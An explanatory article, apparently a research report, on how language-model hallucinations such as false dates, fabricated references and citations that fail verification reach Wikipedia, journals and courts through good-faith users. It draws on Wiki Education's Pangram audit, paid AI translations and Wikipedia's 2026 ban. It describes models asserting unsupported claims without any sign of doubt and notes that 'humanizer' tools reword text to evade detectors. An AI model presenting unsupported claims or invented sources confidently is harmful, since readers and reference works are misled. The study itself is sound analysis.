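# How well-meaning users pass confident AI errors into encyclopedias, journals and courts

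## From a chatbot's answer to a reference work: the steps and the terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of what they write is false, and the false sentences read much like the true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Some end up in encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and court filings, and the person who puts them there is often a student, researcher or lawyer who doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

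A common explanation is that people believe chatbot errors because the prose is smooth and confident. If that is right, a model that accurately expressed its uncertainty should slow the spread of errors. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because field cases rarely show what the person who carried an error into a published work was thinking, and experiments that measure what people believe when they read an answer almost never follow the text to publication.

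### Five steps

Suppose a student writing an encyclopedia article about a covered bridge asks a chatbot when the bridge opened. The chatbot answers 1874, but the correct year is 1881. (This example is invented.) The wrong date must pass through five steps before strangers rely on it.

First, a model produces it. Models guess because of how developers train and score them, and nothing in the sentence marks this date as a guess. A confident error is a false or unsupported statement that a model gives without any sign of doubt. How common such errors are depends heavily on the model and the question. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. By contrast, Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions a test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, where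 ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references.

Next, the student believes the date, perhaps because the chatbot's answer is fluent, coherent and authoritative in tone. Shao suggests that these qualities may make hallucinations credible, but adds that the idea still needs testing. A student with an hour left before the deadline may skip this step and paste the date in without forming any opinion about it.

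The third step is copying without checking. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 39 admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them, whether or not the entries came from AI. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 cited AI-suggested papers they had not read. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the real figures may well be higher.

Next, a reviewer misses the error. On Wikipedia the reviewer is another volunteer editor, at a journal it is a referee, and in court it is the opposing lawyer or the judge. Of the 30 reviewers in the same survey, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. This is partly because checking takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and a single paper may have 30 to 50 references. Referees also generally presume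 that authors have read what they cite.

Finally, other people and other models reuse the date, which is now attributed to the encyclopedia instead of the chatbot. A travel writer copies it, and a developer trains the next model on the page. This has already begun with scientific references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, the search engine for academic work, that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. A careful researcher who looks up a fake reference may therefore find it there. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also point out that developers often train models on the archives that now contain the fakes.

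Reuse of an error does not require AI. Xu and colleagues looked for mistakes that several papers shared and found the same wrong title for a 2020 machine-learning paper in 16 other papers. The most likely source was the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Each new citation also makes a bad reference look more credible. Similarly, readers tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

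*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that complete errors could remain in the supply of text even after new articles had stopped endorsing them. In its experiments, models wrote articles after being given either earlier model-generated articles or matched replacements from outside. The experiments tracked which claims the new articles contained separately from whether the articles endorsed them. The results are evidence about what passes from model to model, but only weak evidence about what human readers come to believe.

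### Good faith

A good-faith user is someone who passes on AI text without intending to deceive anyone about the facts, whether or not they were allowed to use AI. A student who hides their chatbot use from a teacher who banned it has broken a rule, and perhaps lied about it, but is still a good-faith user if they meant the year they copied, 1874, to be correct.

Vandals want to damage the page, while hoaxers want readers to believe something the hoaxers know is false. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) describes two Wikipedia hoaxes, an article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, that stayed up from 2007 to 2012, and one on "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal deity, that stayed up for nine years. The technology magazine Input describes another hoax, in which an anonymous prankster credited a university friend, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the toaster and supplied a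 hastily photoshopped portrait. Propagandists and some marketers plant a claim in a minor outlet, wait for a bigger one to repeat it, and then cite the bigger one, a tactic known as trading up the chain.

An honest mistake can last longer than most hoaxes. In 1887 the physician Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech titled *O Uplavici*, which means "About Dysentery". A German journal printed an abstract, left out Hlava's name and catalogued the piece under its title, and later indexers mistook the title for an author's name. According to El Louadi, medical authors cited "Dr. O. Uplavici" for some 50 years, until the researcher Clifford Dobell uncovered the story in 1938.

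Shao uses "misinformation" for any content that contradicts the best available evidence and "disinformation" only for intentional falsehoods. An AI error that a user passes on in good faith is therefore misinformation but not disinformation. The distinction matters in practice because a warning of doubt might prompt a well-meaning student to check a date, whereas a hoaxer would delete the warning. Outsiders can seldom verify intent, however, since an invented reference looks the same whether its author was careless or deceptive. "Good faith" in a field case is thus usually only a reasonable presumption.

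### Three kinds of fault

People use "hallucination" for at least three different faults, and a count of one is not a count of the others.

If a bridge opened in 1881, an article that says it opened in 1874 makes a false claim, with or without a footnote. If the footnote cites a county history that was never written, the article has a fabricated source. If the county history exists but doesn't give an opening date, the problem is failed verification, which means that a real source doesn't contain the claim. The claim may be true even when the footnote has one of these problems. For example, the chatbot could have given the correct year and cited a nonexistent book.

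The three also differ in how hard they are to catch. A search of a library catalogue or citation index will usually expose a fabricated source. Failed verification takes longer to catch because somebody has to find the book and read the relevant pages. A false claim can be harder still, since the books may disagree or may all be wrong. Much of the large-scale research counts fabricated references because they are easy to count. Zhao and colleagues regard real references that do not support the claim as more prevalent and harder to detect.

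### Fluency and confidence

"Fluency" has two meanings that are easily confused. In psychology, processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a statement, and repetition increases it. In everyday use, fluent text is well written. A clumsy advertising slogan becomes easy to process by the hundredth hearing, while an elegant paragraph on an unfamiliar branch of law may still be hard to follow. So an experiment showing that repetition makes statements seem truer does not by itself show that good prose has the same effect.

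A confident tone is also different from calibrated confidence. Tone is a matter of wording. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are correct. A confident tone would be useful information if a model used it only when it was nearly always right. A model that put a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" in front of every sentence, including the ones it almost never gets wrong, would be badly calibrated even though it sounded modest.

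### A simple accounting

The steps up to publication fit into one line of arithmetic:

errors published = claims offered × share wrong × share accepted unchecked × share missed by review

Believing and copying share a single factor, because what counts for the total is whether the user lets the claim through. Take some invented numbers. A chatbot offers 1,000 claims and 5% of them are wrong, which makes 50. Users accept 70% of those without checking, which leaves 35. Reviewers miss 80% of the 35, and 28 errors reach print:

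1,000 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28

Halving any one factor halves the result. A developer who cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5% therefore achieves as much as reviewers who go from catching a fifth of the errors to three fifths. Doubling the number of claims offered would cancel either improvement.

There are real figures for the last factor, at least for fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past the moderators of arXiv, a large public archive of scientific manuscripts. They also followed 2,241 manuscripts from bioRxiv, a similar archive for biology, into journals and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published version. The invented 80% is therefore not far-fetched, although arXiv's moderators do not aim to audit reference lists. This field evidence does not show whether any of the authors believed the works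 they cited were real.

The formula's factors are not independent. A confident error may be more likely than a hesitant one both to convince the user and to get past the reviewer. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each share is measured on the errors that survived the previous step, but researchers usually measure the shares separately, on different people and texts.

The effect appears in the same invented example if 25 of the 50 wrong claims are confident and 25 are hesitant. Users accept all the confident ones and 10 of the hesitant ones, which is still 35 out of 50, or 70%. If reviewers saw all 50, they would miss every confident error and 15 of the hesitant ones, which is still 80%. But they see only the 35 that users accepted, and they miss all 25 confident errors and 6 of the 10 hesitant ones. As a result, 31 errors are published instead of 28, and about four fifths of them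 are confident, up from half of the original 50.

Finding many confident errors in print does not show that their confidence got them published. If models hardly ever hedge, nearly all of their errors are confident to begin with, so nearly all of the published ones would be too, even if tone had no effect on anybody.

Suppose the model had hedged all 50 wrong claims, and people treated them as they treated the hesitant ones above. Users would accept 20 and reviewers would miss 12 of those. But if users delete the "I'm not sure, but" when they paste, as anyone writing in an encyclopedia's flat style probably would, reviewers see 20 plain assertions and miss all 20. The hedge still prevents 11 of the 31 errors, but only because users accept fewer claims, since reviewers never see it.

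Some field evidence suggests that a related kind of dependence exists. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of non-existent references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators were not checking references systematically, so they were presumably reacting to other weaknesses in the same manuscripts. If so, a fake reference in an otherwise competent paper would be much more likely to get past them than the average suggests.

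Shao explains how hallucinations arise with an image from accident research, in which an error passes through several slices of Swiss cheese where their holes line up. The image also suits the later steps. According to Xu and colleagues, authors in a hurry may check only that a title looks reasonable or that they recognise the name of its author. If the referee does the same, both can miss the same errors.

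### Circular citation before chatbots

Trusted publications were reinforcing each other's mistakes well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In the version Wikipedia's editors know best, somebody adds a claim to an article without a source. A journalist repeats it, usually without mentioning Wikipedia. A later editor, looking for a source, cites the journalist's piece. The claim now has a footnote to a respectable newspaper, so two publications seem to confirm it even though it came from one person.

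The loop gets its nickname from *Citogenesis*, a strip from Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd published in November 2011. In the strip, a man types into Wikipedia that Steven Chu, a future US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A rushed writer then looks Chu up and repeats the claim in a news story, which starts the loop.

Casio introduced the F-91W, a cheap digital watch, in June 1989, but from March 2009 the watch's Wikipedia article gave the year as 1991. In 2011 the BBC ran a piece about the watch that also gave 1991, quite possibly because its writer had consulted Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as trustworthy, so the wrong year stayed even though people who checked primary sources kept finding 1989. In June 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, published an article about the mistake. Editors could then cite KSNV for 1989,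 and they changed the date.

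## Student-written Wikipedia articles: Wiki Education's audit

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that helps university instructors set Wikipedia editing as coursework. Students choose an article related to their course, usually draft new text in a sandbox (a practice page outside the encyclopedia), and then move it into the live article. In autumn 2025, 343 courses took part, and their students added about 5 million words and 49,500 references to 6,250 articles, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program*.

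Most of these students presumably edit in good faith, since they are working for a grade under an instructor's supervision and gain nothing by deliberately adding false information. Wiki Education knows which articles they created, so its staff could examine the whole set instead of only the cases that somebody happened to notice. The audit provides field evidence about the text that reached published articles, but it has no record of what the students believed when they added it.

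### The audit

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Wiki Education's staff spot-checked new editors' work, mainly to make sure the cited sources existed. In the first half of 2025 they kept finding signs of chatbot text, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix such formatting, so the staff worried more about whether the text was accurate.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check all 3,078 articles created through the organisation's programs since 2022. Like other detectors, Pangram estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. It flagged 178 articles, or about 6%. None predated ChatGPT's launch, and the flagged share rose each term. About half of the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking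 the 178 by hand.

Wiki Education expected to find fabricated sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, had any. More than two thirds, at least 119, failed verification because their sources were real and relevant but didn't contain the claims cited to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. The earlier spot checks had looked for nonexistent sources, so they would have passed most of these articles.

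Wiki Education does not say how many sentences had to fail for an article to count as a failure, or how many claims were false. The audit therefore measured unsupported text, an unknown share of which was also false.

Such text is hard to catch. Suppose a student's article on a covered bridge contains the sentence "After the flood of 1884 destroyed the ford downstream, farmers used the bridge to take their grain to the county seat", with a footnote to a county history. The book exists and has a page on the bridge and another on the flood, but it never mentions a ford or grain. A reviewer who looks up the title will find it in a library catalogue, and one who skims the index will find the bridge. The sentence also sounds like something a county history would contain. Only someone who checks it against the relevant pages will notice that the book doesn't support it.

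According to Wiki Education's guide for instructors, *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?*, a hallmark of chatbot text on Wikipedia is information that is generally consistent with the source but doesn't seem to have come from it. *WikiAnnotate* (Ross, 2026) attributes this to training, which blends a vast number of texts together, so a model without access to a particular book's text cannot accurately represent its contents. The model can still produce a likely sentence about a bridge and a likely source for it, but nothing ensures that the source supports the sentence.

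The staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the students had spent writing them. They moved recent work back to sandboxes, cut other articles down to a few lines, and proposed deleting those they thought could not be fixed. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even for articles whose content was entirely hallucinated. They may have been fooled, or they may have thought the topic deserved an article.

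### Training, emails and alerts

Wiki Education could not check everything its students wrote. Checking one term's 49,500 references at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. From autumn 2025 it used the AI detector Pangram, which the company provided in kind, to choose which edits people should check. Its course software sent students' edits, including sandbox edits, to the detector almost as soon as they were made. When the detector flagged an edit, the system automatically emailed the student and alerted staff.

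In a new training module, Wiki Education told students never to copy and paste from a chatbot into Wikipedia, though they could use one to look for gaps in an article or for sources to read. When flagged text reached a live article, staff, instructors or other editors removed it. Some students removed their own text after getting an email about it.

The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, of which 314 concerned live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises, such as evaluating an article or outlining a contribution. The total includes false alarms, because Pangram made errors on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose. The staff stopped sending emails about those exercises and adjusted the software to check only the prose.

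Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn, and 217 of them (3%) had more than one alert. Based on the trend in earlier terms, the organisation had expected about 25% of the new editors (roughly 1,600) to add AI text to articles, but only 5% (roughly 320) had an alert in a live article.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, Wiki Education's follow-up from mid-2026, gives a figure just above 10%, but it uses a different measure. It describes the figure in one place as the share of student-added content that Pangram flagged, and in another as the share of articles flagged. The earlier 5% counted people with an alert in a live article, whereas most of Pangram's flags concern drafts and exercises. AI use therefore did not double between the two posts. In the follow-up's series, the flagged share peaked in spring 2025 and has fallen since the interventions began.

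By then, staff were asking students with flagged text to find the paragraph in the source that supported each claim. Students who could do so were allowed to restore their text. The organisation was also preparing an exercise in which new students would try to verify text that Pangram had flagged in a past student's work.

### Did the interventions cause the drop?

Wiki Education believes that its interventions reduced AI use, and they may well have. But the 25% is an extrapolation, and there was no control group because every student in the program was subject to the new system. The earlier trend might have levelled off anyway, or instructors might have tightened their own rules on AI. English Wikipedia's March 2026 ban on adding chatbot text makes the later figures even harder to interpret.

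A further problem is that Pangram both triggers the emails and measures their success. A student who gets an email in the third week learns that the course has a detector. She may stop using the chatbot, or she may reword its sentences until the emails stop. Either choice lowers the number of alerts, but if she only rewords the sentences, the grain still won't be in the county history.

A fairer test would be to send the emails to a random half of the courses and then have people check a sample of sentences from both halves against their sources, regardless of Pangram's results. Wiki Education might understandably refuse to let half of its students add unverifiable text to a live encyclopedia, but staff could check the work while it was still in sandboxes.

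Evasion probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5% and 25%. Students who paste from a chatbot are usually trying to save effort, and rewording the text takes effort, though software can now do that for them.

### What Pangram catches and misses

Pangram very rarely mistakes old human writing for machine text. Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi, and Ross ran it on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, and it rated all of them human. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher reports the same result for 278 reading responses that students wrote before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

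Recent writing is harder to judge because nobody knows for certain which of it is human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram on 642 abstracts of published papers. It flagged none of those from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Scores tended to be higher for text with many long and academic words, but a bias against that style probably doesn't explain the theology result, because theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, and Pangram flagged none of their abstracts from that period.

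Some of the recent authors probably used AI. Human writing may also have drifted towards the way models write. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) raises this possibility to help explain why a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from its control group of students. If such drift is common, a clean record on old essays is weaker evidence of how often Pangram wrongly flags new ones.

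Karr and colleagues also had Google's Gemini rewrite the abstracts, which shows how the detector handles different uses of AI:

| What happened to the abstract | Share Pangram flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini wrote a new one from the article | about 97% |
| Gemini polished the human one, 2013–15 | 64% |
| Gemini polished the human one, 2023–25 | 80% |
| Gemini rewrote it, then a "humanizer" reworded it | under 4% |

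The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, because the instructions asked for better prose and at least some changes. Even so, a detector's flag cannot distinguish a student who pasted in a chatbot's paragraph from one who had a chatbot polish her own. A student can also hide AI use with a humanizer, a program that rewords machine text to get it past detectors.

Pangram misses some undisguised AI text as well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested it on 105 articles from websites that earlier reports had identified as producing AI text. If AI wrote all of the articles, Pangram missed 31.4% of them. It can also misjudge documents that mix human and AI writing. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), it rated a French article 93% human even though the article included passages openly credited to ChatGPT.

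These tests used different versions of Pangram on different kinds of writing, so none gives an error rate for student Wikipedia articles. Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the sources, not as proof. It acknowledges that it has no good way to estimate how much AI text the detector misses in its own programs, so the 178 articles are probably an undercount of those written with some use of AI.

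### The missing baseline

The staff found that most of the flagged articles failed verification, but they did not check the other 2,900. If just 5% of those would also have failed, that would be 145 more failures, possibly more than in the flagged group. The audit is therefore weak evidence on how much of the unsupported text in student articles comes from AI.

Within days, several readers in a forum discussion that ColinWright (2026) started wanted to know how often human editors' citations fail. One recalled a Wikipedia article that wrongly described the hosts of a podcast as being from GitHub, a website for software developers, and cited an episode that didn't support the claim. An editor had added the claim on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

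Another reader wondered whether AI had written many more of the articles and Pangram had caught only the bad ones. That is plausible, even though Pangram can't detect bad footnotes. It is best at detecting unaltered chatbot text, which is what students submit when they paste without reading. A student who checks each source and corrects the text will probably change much of the wording. The flagged articles may therefore over-represent the least careful users. If so, AI-assisted articles as a whole would fail less often than the audit suggests.

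Bad footnotes were a known problem before ChatGPT, when *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) tested a system for finding citations that fail verification. Many of the failed citations linked to an overly general address, such as a newspaper's website instead of the specific article. This is a more careless error than the one in the bridge example, and a reviewer who clicks the link will notice it at once.

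Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest thing to a published baseline in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*. They split the sentences of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into small claims and had a language model compare the claims with whatever cited sources were freely available online. The model judged 26.5% of the claims in the main text, below the introduction, to be unsupported. On a trial set of 160 claims, its agreement with human judges was only moderate, about the same as the judges' agreement with one another.

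This figure cannot simply be set against Wiki Education's two thirds, which is a share of articles. A long article with one bad claim in it might count as a failure or not, depending on how strict the checker is. Even the step from claims to sentences makes a large difference. If every sentence contained three claims and each had an independent 26.5% chance of being unsupported, 60% of sentences would have at least one fault:

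1 − 0.735³ ≈ 0.60

The faults probably cluster, which would lower the share of faulty sentences. Walden and colleagues also left out printed books and anything behind a paywall, and their subjects were notable people rather than university course topics.

Still, the flagged articles look much worse than ordinary Wikipedia. Having nearly every cited sentence fail is far worse than having a quarter of claims lack support, as in ordinary articles. It is still unknown how the flagged articles compare with the work of students who didn't use AI, who also misread sources and add footnotes in a hurry. Wiki Education could have found out by mixing in 178 unflagged articles from the same terms without telling the checkers which were which. That would have taken roughly another month of work.

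So far, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Cummings and Ross's results on these students have appeared as preliminary findings in Wiki Education's posts, and mostly concern how often Pangram flags text. In May 2026, Ross was still recruiting experienced Wikipedia editors, at $21 for every five articles, to rate articles in detail, including for faults typical of AI. The ratings are meant to train a tool that can measure how AI use affects quality. If they cover enough unflagged student work, they could also provide the comparison that the audit lacks.

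### What the students knew and believed

When instructors asked about flagged text, many students swore they had written it themselves. Some were presumably hiding their use of AI. Others may have been sincere, because AI is now built into ordinary writing tools. Many said they had "just" used Grammarly, which began as a grammar checker and now also rewrites and composes text. Ross notes that users of such tools can't always tell how much of their text came from a model. In Wiki Education's experience, Pangram never flags Grammarly's smallest corrections, but it does flag text produced with the more advanced features.

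A student might also forget which sentences came from a chatbot, a kind of memory error that psychologists have tested directly. A few students had copied a section of an existing article into their sandbox to work on, without realising that an earlier editor had written it with AI.

The Grammarly cases matter for any explanation based on a confident tone, because copyediting software can introduce an error without giving the student a confident answer to believe. Wiki Education warns instructors that AI copyediting can distort the meaning of a sentence. In an invented example, the county history mentions a local belief that farmers once took grain over the bridge, and the student correctly writes that they "may have" done so. The software shortens this to "farmers took their grain over the bridge", and she doesn't notice that the sentence no longer matches its source.

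The audit contains no evidence about whether students who pasted in a chatbot's answer believed it, or whether its tone or footnote persuaded them. Wiki Education came closest to asking in an anonymous survey in seven classes, which produced 102 responses about using AI. The survey covered which tool students used, what they typed, what they did with the output and whether it helped. Students said AI had helped in 87% of the responses, and none mentioned using it to draft text. The published results don't include how far students trusted the output.

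Interviews can reveal more about editors' motives. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) reports interviews with Wikipedia editors about their use of language models, in which new editors often said that the models had encouraged them to contribute. One said they asked an AI about a topic first because research meant travelling to libraries and paying for transport. Avoiding that expense would be just as good a reason to use a chatbot that hedged every sentence.

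In its audit, Wiki Education's staff found that most of the edits they eventually reverted had "seemed acceptable with a cursory review". Wikipedia's article-rating software has a similar weakness. According to Ross, it relies on features such as length and the number of citations, headings and images, so it can't distinguish excellent work from a good AI imitation.

This supports the idea that errors pass review more easily when an article looks polished, but a confident tone is only part of what makes it look that way. The flagged articles also had plausible content and real, relevant sources, and the audit could not separate the effects of tone, content and sources. A footnote to a real book may well reassure a reviewer more than a confident sentence does. Encyclopedias are written in flat assertions, so a confident tone hardly distinguishes a chatbot's sentence from a careful editor's.

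Failed verification also complicates the proposal that models state their uncertainty. A model could assign 95% confidence to the true claim that farmers took grain over the bridge without having any information on whether the county history mentions it. To warn the student about the footnote, it would have to state a separate confidence that the book supports the sentence.

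## English Wikipedia: paid translators, AI tags and the 2026 ban

Using a chatbot to translate an existing article should be safer than using one to write a new article, because the original already contains the facts and the footnotes that support them. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. In about three years, some 80 OKA translators published 10,000 articles in several languages.

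Other editors then found material in the translations that didn't belong there. Like the student audit, the case is field evidence. It includes the errors and much about the translators' working conditions, but little about what they believed.

### The Open Knowledge Association

An OKA translator chooses an article, has a language model draft the translation, reviews the draft and publishes it under their own Wikipedia account. The review is supposed to cover the facts and citations as well as the wording.

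In 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who edits as Chaotic Enby, describes checking a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles. The draft cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page doesn't mention the family. Lebleu also found translations with swapped sources or new, unsourced sentences. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources.

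Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list instead of looking for bad ones, which suggests that such errors were not rare. Still, a few articles out of 10,000 cannot give a reliable error rate. The wrong page number in the La Bourdonnaye footnote may already have been in the French article. The extra paragraphs are clearer evidence, since a translation shouldn't add material.

An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and asked for 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. A translator working the full 40 hours would earn about $2.30 an hour and have two to eight hours for each article. According to OKA's *Instructions for editors*, the translators are usually new to Wikipedia. Editors who reviewed their work complained that many of the translators had very poor English and either didn't read their translations or couldn't see the errors.

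OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that the organisation pays by the hour, not by the article, and sets no fixed quota. He said some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked, and he blamed their enthusiasm and speed, not pressure from OKA. He may be right about those people, but a new translator could easily read the advertisement's "5 to 20 articles a week" as a target.

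OKA's own figures suggest that the target was hard to meet with careful work. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), Zimmermann describes an evaluation of 119 translations from late 2025, covering 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. At that pace, a full-time translator would finish four or five a week. The articles may have been longer than usual, and people may work more slowly when their corrections are being recorded. Even so, translating 20 articles a week, the advertisement's upper figure, would leave less than a quarter of those nine hours for each.

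The translators in the evaluation changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. About three quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without review. However, the evaluation counted only the errors that translators caught, so it leaves out those that reached readers.

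Zimmermann says editors had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for serious problems, and in most of those the problems affected only a small part. He argues that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions or a wave of suspensions. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because editors can flag only what they have examined. Wiki Education's staff had to go looking to find more than a hundred student articles that failed verification, some of them years old.

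#### Warnings that translators already had

A public spreadsheet for OKA translators instructed them to paste the opening of an article into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep any suggestions that made it more readable. The instructions included a warning not to change the content without first checking that what Gemini said was correct. An earlier version recommended xAI's chatbot, Grok, until an in-house comparison found ChatGPT and Claude more accurate.

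These translators knew, or had at least been told in their instructions, that the model could be wrong, which is a reason to doubt that general warnings are enough. It is weaker evidence against having the model mark specific low-confidence sentences, because a translator with an afternoon to finish an article could check one marked sentence much more easily than all 40.

Zimmermann describes the most serious case as a bad editorial decision that the AI draft made easier to miss. A translator added content that wasn't in the original, including a citation to a page on an unrelated subject. He thinks the main risk comes when translators act as editors by filling gaps or drawing inferences. If he is right, a model's confidence in its translation would be of little use. That confidence could be high for every French sentence even if the model had no basis for the paragraph the translator asked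 it to add.

OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence unless they have personally checked that its inline sources support it. It is also testing a step in which a second model compares the translation with the original. This should be good at catching added paragraphs, but it won't catch a footnote that was already wrong in the French article, because the translation will match it. Finding that error requires the slower work of checking the cited book.

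Wikipedia's editors restricted OKA's translators rather than banning their translations outright. An OKA translator who receives four correctly applied warnings for failed verification within six months will be blocked if editors find another example. Editors may then presume that the blocked translator's contributions are bad and delete them, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for the text. Zimmermann accepted the rule but would have preferred one that applied to everybody.

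#### Editions that their authors could not read

In Wikipedia's smallest language editions, some contributors have published machine translations in languages they didn't know. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how non-speakers filled much of the Greenlandic edition with text containing meaningless words and absurd factual errors. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. In September 2025, a Wikimedia committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. In its decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee noted that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Because the non-speakers couldn't read what they published, they can't have been persuaded by good prose and must have either trusted the tool or not thought much about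 whether it worked.

### The rules on AI text

English Wikipedia's volunteers write most of its rules. In August 2025 they began allowing immediate deletion of some AI-written pages, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* recounts. Until then, a suspect article could stay up for a week while editors discussed it. The rule, known as G15, covers pages that a language model generated and no human reviewed. Editors typically use it for blatant cases, such as an article that still contains the chatbot's remark "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

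Someone who leaves the chatbot's greeting in probably hasn't read what they pasted, so the text's tone can hardly have convinced them. The cases that are easiest to delete are therefore poor evidence that confident prose misleads people. A user who was convinced by the prose may well have read it closely enough to remove the greeting.

In November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It did not cover additions to existing articles (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Lebleu then proposed a broader rule with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair AI text. Lebleu was worried about the growing amount of AI text from people and about AI agents, which can edit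 around the clock. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles in early March 2026.

Editors approved the proposal on 20 March 2026 by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with exceptions for copyediting and translation.

Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Within days of the vote, editors narrowed this exception's wording from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the version that appears in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Both versions include a caution that a model may change a passage's meaning so that its sources no longer support it. Wiki Education gives instructors a similar warning.

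Translation from another language's Wikipedia has its own conditions. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, a translator must:

- know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate;
- remove all hallucinations and violations of Wikipedia's main content policies;
- check the sources in the original article and make sure that the translation reflects them fairly.

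Translators can keep an unreviewed draft outside the encyclopedia if they label it as needing review by someone who knows both languages. OKA can therefore continue its work, though the Greenlandic contributors would have failed the first condition.

The March rule restricts how people write, whether or not the result is true, so a good-faith user who pastes in an accurate chatbot paragraph with a sound footnote still breaks it. This saves reviewers from having to check every sentence before they can object. Wikipedia's essay on large language models refers to an informal social contract in which contributors put in enough effort that others don't have to clean up after them. Chatbots upset this arrangement because a paragraph that takes ten seconds to produce can take a reviewer an hour to check.

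David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough. Zimmermann thinks a blanket restriction rules out careful, disclosed experiments like the one he believes OKA to be. Much depends on enforcement, since an editor who hides their AI use well may never be challenged. Because some people write like chatbots, a suspicious style alone doesn't justify sanctions under the guideline.

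Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned anyone who pastes text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning reaches good-faith users before they publish, and it doesn't depend on how confident the text sounds or how well calibrated the model is. Comparing edits from before and after that date could help show whether such warnings make people check their sources, although some users will retype the text instead of pasting it.

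### How reviewers find AI text

An editor who suspects that a model wrote part of an article can tag the page, which displays a banner and adds the page to a cleanup list. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected every such tag from October 2024 to September 2026, a total of 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages.

Three of the 797 editors who placed tags were responsible for 70% of those whose author could be identified. They placed about 7,700 tags, an average of more than 2,500 each, while the other 794 editors averaged around four. The total therefore depends heavily on how three volunteers spend their time. If one of them took a month off, the count would fall even if contributors were adding as much AI text as before.

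Tagging has become somewhat less concentrated. The most active editor placed 53% of the tags in June 2026 and 25% in September, while the number of people tagging rose from 128 to 163.

#### Reasons for suspicion

About half of the tags came with a written reason, and almost all of those dated from December 2025 or later. The reasons concerned wording, formatting, content, the presumed behaviour of the author, or just a feeling that the text was artificial. Editors often complained of a promotional tone, "peacock phrasing" or writing that was "too enthusiastic".

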